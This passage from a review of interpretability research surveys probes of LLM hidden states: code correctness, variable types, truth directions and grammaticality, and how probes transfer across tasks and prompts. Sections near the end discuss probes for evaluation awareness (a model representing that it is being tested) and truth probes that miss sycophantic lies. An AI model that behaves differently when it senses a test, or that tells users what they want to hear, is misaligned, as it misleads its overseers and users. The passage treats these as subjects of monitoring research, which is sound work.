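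Replacement words also need to be chosen carefully. When Heimersheim and Janiak replaced `param`, the keyword that starts each docstring line, with `arg`, they found that the model treats `param` specially. The model also treats the name `self` specially.

### Correct and incorrect programs

A researcher can label whole programs as correct or incorrect by running their tests. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a model's internal states for correct and incorrect solutions to the same task. In four models, the resulting measure ranked programs better than the model's output probabilities or its stated confidence. But two solutions to the same task may differ in length, style and method as well as correctness.

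*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) uses closer pairs, made by applying fixed rules that introduce a single fault into a working program. The researchers chose rules because asking a language model to insert errors can result in some wrong labels. They also rewrote each faulty program without changing its behaviour. If the rewrite changes a probe's score as much as the fault does, the probe is probably responding to the edit rather than to the fault.

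A probe may predict whether code will be correct before the model writes it. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used Qwen3-4B's hidden state at the last token of each of 444 programming tasks to predict whether its first attempt would be correct, with an AUC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and removing the linear effect of length from the states left 0.842. The probe may be detecting how difficult the task is, but it cannot be detecting a bug, because no code exists yet.

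### Types and misleading names

In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2024) built their pairs from real GitHub code. They started with a type that StarCoderBase predicted correctly, then renamed variables or types, or removed other type annotations, until the prediction was wrong. In one program, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the prediction from `dict` to `Repository`, a type the model had made up.

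They then took the average difference between the last-token states before and after the edits, and added it to the states of new programs that the model got wrong. The table shows how often this corrected Python predictions in the 1-billion-parameter model.

| Edit | Computed vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 90% | 10% |
| Remove annotations | 48% | 20% |
| Rename variables | 24% | 17% |

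A vector from TypeScript code worked almost as well on Python programs with renamed types (85%), which suggests that the model handles types similarly in both languages. For renamed variables, the computed vector was only slightly better than a random one.

Edits that preserve a program's behaviour can still remove evidence about its types. A Python program runs the same without its type annotations, but they help a reader infer other types, so a wrong prediction after their removal does not show that the model was relying on something irrelevant. Lucchetti and Guha also kept editing each program until the model failed, so the two programs in a pair can differ in many places.

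Gorgone and Carcassi used generated programs, which gave them more control. Each program defines two functions that accept different types, and the model has to choose the one that fits a variable. They randomised all names and trained probes at the last marker. They then tested the probes on programs whose names contradict the types, such as an integer called `var_str`. These are the results for Python without annotations, in percentage points above a control probe trained on random labels:

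| What the probe predicts | Model | Random names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of the variable | CodeLlama | 84 | 61 |
| Type of the variable | SantaCoder | 85 | 76 |
| Type of the function's result | CodeLlama | 44 | 32 |
| Type of the function's result | SantaCoder | 40 | 32 |

The control's accuracy was close to chance for eight types, so a lead of 84 points means the probes were about 96% accurate. The states clearly reflect more than names. But the variable's type is often easy to recognise from its value, as in `n = 30328`. The result's type takes an extra step to infer, and the probes did much worse on it. The probes were at most 12 points above the control on the choice of function, which the model actually has to make.

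### An illustration with a variable's type

The prompts in this example are an illustration, and none of the studies above tested them. In this function, the second line fixes the type of `item`, ten lines before the point where the model has to continue:

```python
def check(data):
    item = len(data)
    seen = set()
    for row in data:
        if row in seen:
            print("repeat")
        else:
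            seen.add(row)
            print("new")
    print("checked")
    print("done")
    return item +
```

If `data` is a list of words, `len(data)` is an integer and `repr(data)` is a string, so a plausible next token is a number for `len(data)` and a quotation mark for `repr(data)`.

| Version | Second line | Last line | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `item = len(data)` | `return item +` | Integer |
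| Matched pair | `item = repr(data)` | `return item +` | String |
| Renamed control | `entry = len(data)` | `return entry +` | Integer |

The matched prompts differ by one word, with `item = len(data)` making `item` an integer and `item = repr(data)` making it a string. The researcher can confirm both types by running the code, and she should check that `len` and `repr` have the same number of tokens. Because `len` also suggests counting, a difference between the model's internal states may reflect that idea instead of the type. A second pair, `id(data)` and `ascii(data)`, also gives an integer and a string, but neither function involves counting. She could also write a program that assigns `len(data)` to `item` and `repr(data)` to another variable, then swap the two calls in a second version. A state that reflects only which functions appear in the program would be the same in both versions.

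The control prompt, with the variable renamed, should give the same reading as the original. If the reading changes, the model may be relying on names, but the cause could also be that the new name is rarer or splits into more tokens. If the reading stays the same, the researcher has tested only a neutral name. A misleading name, such as `text` for an integer, would be a harder test.

**The token to read** is `item` in the last line. The first `item` comes before `len`, so its state cannot contain the type. At the last `item`, the model may not have retrieved the type yet, because it needs the type only after the plus sign. The state at the plus sign is more likely to reflect the type, but it may contain only a prediction that the next token is a digit or a quotation mark.

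**The attribute prompt** could be `# The Python type of x is`, with the state inserted at `x`. The reader should output "int" for the original and "str" for its partner. Because `x` is often a number in code, the reader may output "int" even with nothing inserted, so the researcher needs the unpatched baseline. As with Spain and Madrid, the reader may also supply the answer itself from a state that preserves only the word `len`, so a text-only baseline would probably succeed too.

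To test whether the model uses the information read from its state, a researcher can patch the state at the last `item` from the `repr` version into the `len` version and see whether the next token changes from a number to a quotation mark. If it doesn't, she should repeat the patch at the plus sign, because the model may retrieve the type there directly from the second line.

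## Which prompt styles carry over between tasks

The prompts "The largest city in x" and "# The Python type of x is" have the same form, although one is about countries and the other about code. Researchers would save a lot of work if they could take a prompt or a probe that works on one task and use it on another. This could mean three different things:

1. An inspection prompt works unchanged on hidden states from a new task.
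2. A probe trained on one task's states also works on another task's states.
3. A probe keeps working when someone rewords the source prompts for the same task.

The claim that a prompt style carries over between tasks and the claim that a probe does need separate evidence. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* inserted states into runs that requested only the answer. It did this for several tasks, but trained a separate probe for each one to predict which states would lead to the right answer. Using the same request across tasks doesn't show that a single probe would have been enough. Even a probe that transfers perfectly from sums to geography under one wording may fail on both under another.

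### Reusing an inspection prompt

In 2024, Hussein and colleagues expected description and attribute prompts to be useful across many tasks. They had some evidence for description prompts, having used the one about Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung unchanged for countries, people and TV shows, and again for two-step questions. For those questions, the descriptions helped to show which source layers already represented the right entity. A researcher could then use a state from one of these layers in a separate patch that answers the question.

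Later researchers mostly kept the form of the description prompt and replaced the examples. Li and colleagues used names paired with countries, and InSPEcT uses classification tasks paired with their labels. Attribute prompts have to change with every property. Hussein and colleagues suggested generating them from structured data such as Wikipedia's. This would take little effort, but each prompt would need testing because small changes in wording can greatly affect the results.

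The token identity prompt is the easiest to reuse because it assumes almost nothing about the task. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) tests it on many two-step tasks, in which a model has to find an intermediate result $f(x)$ and then the answer $g(f(x))$. The researchers used the prompt to track both results through the layers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In tasks where the model seemed to take both steps, the signal for the intermediate result grew before or together with the signal for the answer, so the prompt can reveal more than the next token.

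The results were mostly similar to those from the logit lens, so the prompt added little here. The reader could also have done the second step itself after the insertion, which would make the answer appear earlier than it does in the original run.

Failures on a new task are hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that an inserted state can push the reader's internal states outside the range it normally handles. A prompt that works with states taken from names might therefore fail with states taken from an equals sign, even if those states contain the answer. Trained readers have a similar problem, since adapters often do worse on kinds of vectors missing from their training data.

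So far, the 2024 expectation has held better for the form of these prompts than for their exact wording. None of these studies tested it more directly by running one fixed description prompt on states from names, sums, reviews and programs.

### A truth probe on facts and sums

There is more evidence about probes. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested whether a probe that separates true from false statements in one task also works in others. They used nine tasks:

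| Task | What the model has to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." |
| F1 | A negated fact | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." |
| F2 | Two facts | Two sentences like F0, joined by "and" |
| F3 | A count over two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." |
| F4 | A count over five cities | The same form with a longer list |
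| F5 | Counts for two countries | The same form with six cities |
| A1 | One operation | "37 + 15 = 52." |
| A2 | Two operations | "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48." |
| A3 | Three operations | "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13." |

Half of the statements in each task were false. In the arithmetic tasks, each wrong result was within 10 of the right one, so the model could not reject it by rough size alone.

They presented every task in five ways. One was the statement alone. In the other four, a request came before the statement and "Answer:" after it:

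| Name | Request |
|---|---|
| ask-correct | "Is the following correct?" |
| ask-t/f | "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?" |
| ask-able | "Are you able to evaluate the following statement according to its truthfulness?" |
| ask-arith | "Are you able to evaluate the following arithmetic expression according to its correctness?" |

They trained a linear probe on the last token's state at every layer. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

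Changing only the layer could reverse the result. Probes trained on F0 were almost perfect on F0 from layer 4. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUC on the negated statements of F1 was close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. The early probes may have detected whether the city and country belong together, which they don't in a true negated statement such as "Paris is not in Australia." From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe worked on both tasks. The arithmetic tasks and the longer counts became readable only in later layers, so no single layer was best for every task.

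At layer 25 of 32, when the prompt contained no request, probes trained on A1 transferred well to the simple facts of F0 to F2 (mean AUC 0.96), but probes trained on A2 transferred poorly. With the three general requests (ask-correct, ask-t/f and ask-able), the mean AUC rose to 1.0 for A1 and 0.96 for A2. Probes trained on A3 also improved, except with ask-correct, where their AUC was only 0.59 even on A3 itself.

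### General and arithmetic-specific requests

The arithmetic-specific request led to weaker transfer from sums to simple facts than the general requests did. Poulis and colleagues did not test why, but their controls narrow the possible reasons.

Two controls replaced the request with "Read the following sentence." or the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright." and kept "Answer:" at the end. Transfer was about the same as with no request, so extra words and an answer cue are not enough to change it much. Another control kept "Is the following correct?" but removed the cue. The resulting probe directions were very similar to those for the statement alone. This control measured only the angle between directions, but it suggests that the request matters mainly when the model is about to answer.

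A general request sets the model the same task for "37 + 15 = 52" and "The city of Paris is in France", so its internal states before the answer may contain a similar verdict in both cases. A request to evaluate an "arithmetic expression" fits only the first statement, so the model may treat the sentence about Paris as a mistake in the prompt and prepare a different kind of answer.

This explanation is plausible because the ask-able and ask-arith prompts are almost the same, except that one asks about the truthfulness of a statement and the other about the correctness of an arithmetic expression. The word "correctness" is probably not the problem, because "Is the following correct?" worked well for probes trained on A1 and A2. A researcher could check the explanation by training a probe on sums with the arithmetic request and testing it on facts with the general one. If transfer recovers,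 the mismatch between the request and the factual statements caused the problem.

The benefit of general requests also depends on the model. In the two Gemma models that Poulis and colleagues tested, the benefit was larger for probes trained on the counting tasks F3 to F5 than for probes trained on arithmetic.

### Why transfer to harder tasks stayed low

The probes did not work well on the longer counts with any request. A probe trained on F3 had an AUC of only 0.57 on F4, whereas one trained on F4 reached 0.82. F4's states therefore contain some information about the right answer, but it does not lie along the direction that works for F3.

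The two tasks look alike, but a model can solve F3 without counting, because it can check each of the two cities separately, as in F2. Poulis and colleagues trained and tested probes on lists of the same length, and found that performance dropped at three cities but fell very little further at four or five. The need to count seems to matter more than list length.

In multi-step arithmetic, a probe trained on A2 scored below 0.65 on A3, and the states for true and false A3 statements overlapped heavily. If the model hasn't worked out the result by the last token, asking it to judge the statement gives the probe no new information.

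The study doesn't show how often the model itself judged the harder statements correctly. If the model miscounted the German cities in a list, its internal state might represent a false statement as true, and a probe that read this belief correctly would be marked wrong. Scoring the probes separately on items the model gets right and wrong would help to distinguish probe errors from the model's counting errors.

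Other researchers have also found that truth probes transfer only in some cases. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. The probes generally failed on new tasks, and most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The title overstates this a little, since a similarity of 0.5 is far from orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions. The probes read only the last layer, which may be a poor choice for transfer.

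Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026) found that probes transferred well among five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B but missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another kind of lying scored 0.28 on the five types of truth, well below chance. Probes trained on all the domains together performed well on all of them. A direction that works across tasks can therefore exist even when training on a single task doesn't find it.

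### Rewording the prompt after training

Poulis and colleagues also tested whether probes transfer between prompts on the same task. They trained probes on statements alone, then tested them with "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:" added. Performance on the counting tasks was much worse at most layers, and performance on F0 and F1 fell sharply at some layers. The arithmetic probes' performance fell less.

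Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested fixed probes on multiple-choice questions with three prompts:

- The standard prompt has a system instruction to answer with only a letter, then the question, the options and "Answer:".
- The minimal prompt leaves out the system instruction.
- The verbose prompt has a longer instruction, adds headings and ends with "Your answer (letter only):".

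They trained the probes with the standard prompt to predict the right option, and did not retrain them for the other prompts. Some probes used the state directly. Others used what they call anchored representations, which describe a state by its angles to the states of 300 fixed example questions. If $g(x)$ joins a model's states from all layers for question $x$, and $a_j$ is one of the examples, then the $j$-th number is

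$$r_j(x) = \arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_j)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_j)\rVert}.$$

Every model gets the same number of values, one per example, so a probe trained on one model can run on another. The table gives averages over six sets of trivia questions. The source model in the last row was chosen without using labels from the tested model.

| Probe | AUC, standard prompt | Change, minimal prompt |
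|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same model, direct states | 0.934 | −0.111 |
| Trained on the same model, anchored | 0.937 | −0.081 |
| Trained on another model, anchored | 0.896 | About 0.011 |

For the first two probes, removing one instruction hurt performance more than switching to a probe from another model. The other model's probe could still read the information under the minimal prompt, so that prompt had not removed it. Bakker and Louizos suggest that a probe trained on the same model also picks up features that work only for one model and one style of prompt. They call this tentative because they tested only one family of prompt changes.

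Small rewordings can be harmless, as with the three similar answer cues in the Game of 24. Noël (2026) tested larger changes in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, a study of evaluation awareness, which is whether a model represents that someone is testing it. Noël wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to present a text as ordinary use, then put the same tasks into all 36 combinations. The direction for each combination was the difference between the mean states for the two kinds of prompt.

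Two directions from the same combination, each based on half of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different combinations had an average similarity of 0.37. Larger Qwen2.5 models appeared more aware of evaluations with one combination (a correlation of 0.94 between score and size) and less aware with another (−0.82).

These correlations use only four models. Noël also deliberately chose varied wordings, so researchers who copy each other's prompts would probably see less disagreement. Still, two published studies had reached opposite conclusions about model size, and both results fall within the range for the 36 combinations. Because agreement within a combination was nearly perfect, testing more items with one wording would not have exposed the problem.

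### Grammar probes without a question

Most of the truth probes that transferred best read the model's internal state when it was about to give a verdict. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested transfer by giving 25 models plain sentences without asking them anything. Examples include "These dogs like to jump." and the ungrammatical "These dogs likes to jump."

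Their probe is the difference between two means:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{grammatical}} - \mu_{\text{ungrammatical}}.$$

Each probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if its state $x$, after the overall mean is subtracted, satisfies $\theta^{\top}x > 0$. A probe was trained on each of 40 sets of sentences, each covering one kind of contrast, and tested on all 40. This was done with states from the word where the error becomes clear ("likes") and from the final punctuation mark.

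Probes often worked on grammatical phenomena they weren't trained on, especially in larger models. At the final punctuation mark, the share of successful combinations ranged from 8% in the smallest model to 94% in Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving out tests on the training phenomenon lowered this share by only 2.2 percentage points on average.

But success only means that a probe did significantly better, by at least 5%, than probes trained on shuffled labels. Even in the five best models, accuracy on English sentences averaged only 66.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was higher when a probe was tested on the phenomenon it was trained on than when it was tested on a different one, by 6.6% at the final punctuation mark and 14.0% at the word with the error. The state at a word with an error, such as "likes", probably contains more about verbs in particular, while the state at the full stop contains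 a more general summary.

Li and Kim also checked whether the probes simply detected unlikely sentences. They trained some probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. For the Llama models, probes trained on English worked almost as well in other languages as probes trained in those languages. Transfer from English was much less successful for OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

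### What the tasks have in common

A probe may transfer between tasks because the model represents a property, such as truth, in the same way in both. Two other explanations also fit many of these results. The tasks may share a prompt format that the probe responds to or depends on, or the researcher may read the model's representations in both tasks just as it is about to answer, so that the probe detects the upcoming answer.

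The answer the model is about to give explains one result very well. Bakker and Louizos trained some probes to predict which option the model would choose. When they trained these probes on one trivia dataset and tested them on another within the same model, the AUC was at least 0.991 for every combination. The datasets contain different questions, but the model always answers with an option letter after "Answer:". Probes trained to predict the correct option transferred less consistently, with an AUC of 0.73 from science questions to questions about common misconceptions. The grammar results need another explanation, because the model was not answering a question in those experiments.

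Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the effects of format and content on evaluation probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Earlier probes had learned to tell exam questions from ordinary chat, which differ in both. Devbunova added casual dialogue from a test dataset and user requests rewritten as exam questions. The table shows how often each probe labelled a text as an evaluation.

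| Training texts | Exam questions | Casual test dialogue | User requests | User requests in exam format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions and user requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe clearly detected the format. The second can't rely on format alone, but it may not detect evaluations either. All the user requests came from one dataset and all the casual test dialogue from another, so the probe could have learned to recognise the datasets. Testing it on a new dataset in each format would help to show whether it did.

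A similar experiment could separate all three explanations for truth probes. A researcher would train a probe on true and false sums, using "Is the following correct?" before each sum and "Answer:" after it. She would then test it on sentences about cities, with these prompts:

| Prompt for the city sentences | If the probe detects truth | If it depends on the format | If it detects the upcoming answer |
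|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?", the sentence, "Answer:" | High AUC | High AUC | High AUC |
| The sentence, then "When asked if this was right, the expert said" | High AUC | AUC near 0.5 | High AUC |
| "Is the following wrong?", the sentence, "Answer:" | High AUC | High AUC | AUC near 0 |

In the last row, a true sentence calls for "no", so a probe that detects an upcoming "yes" would score false sentences higher than true ones. The researcher has to check that the model answers "no" to true sentences. If it ignores the word "wrong" and keeps answering "yes" to them, a high AUC would fit all three explanations.
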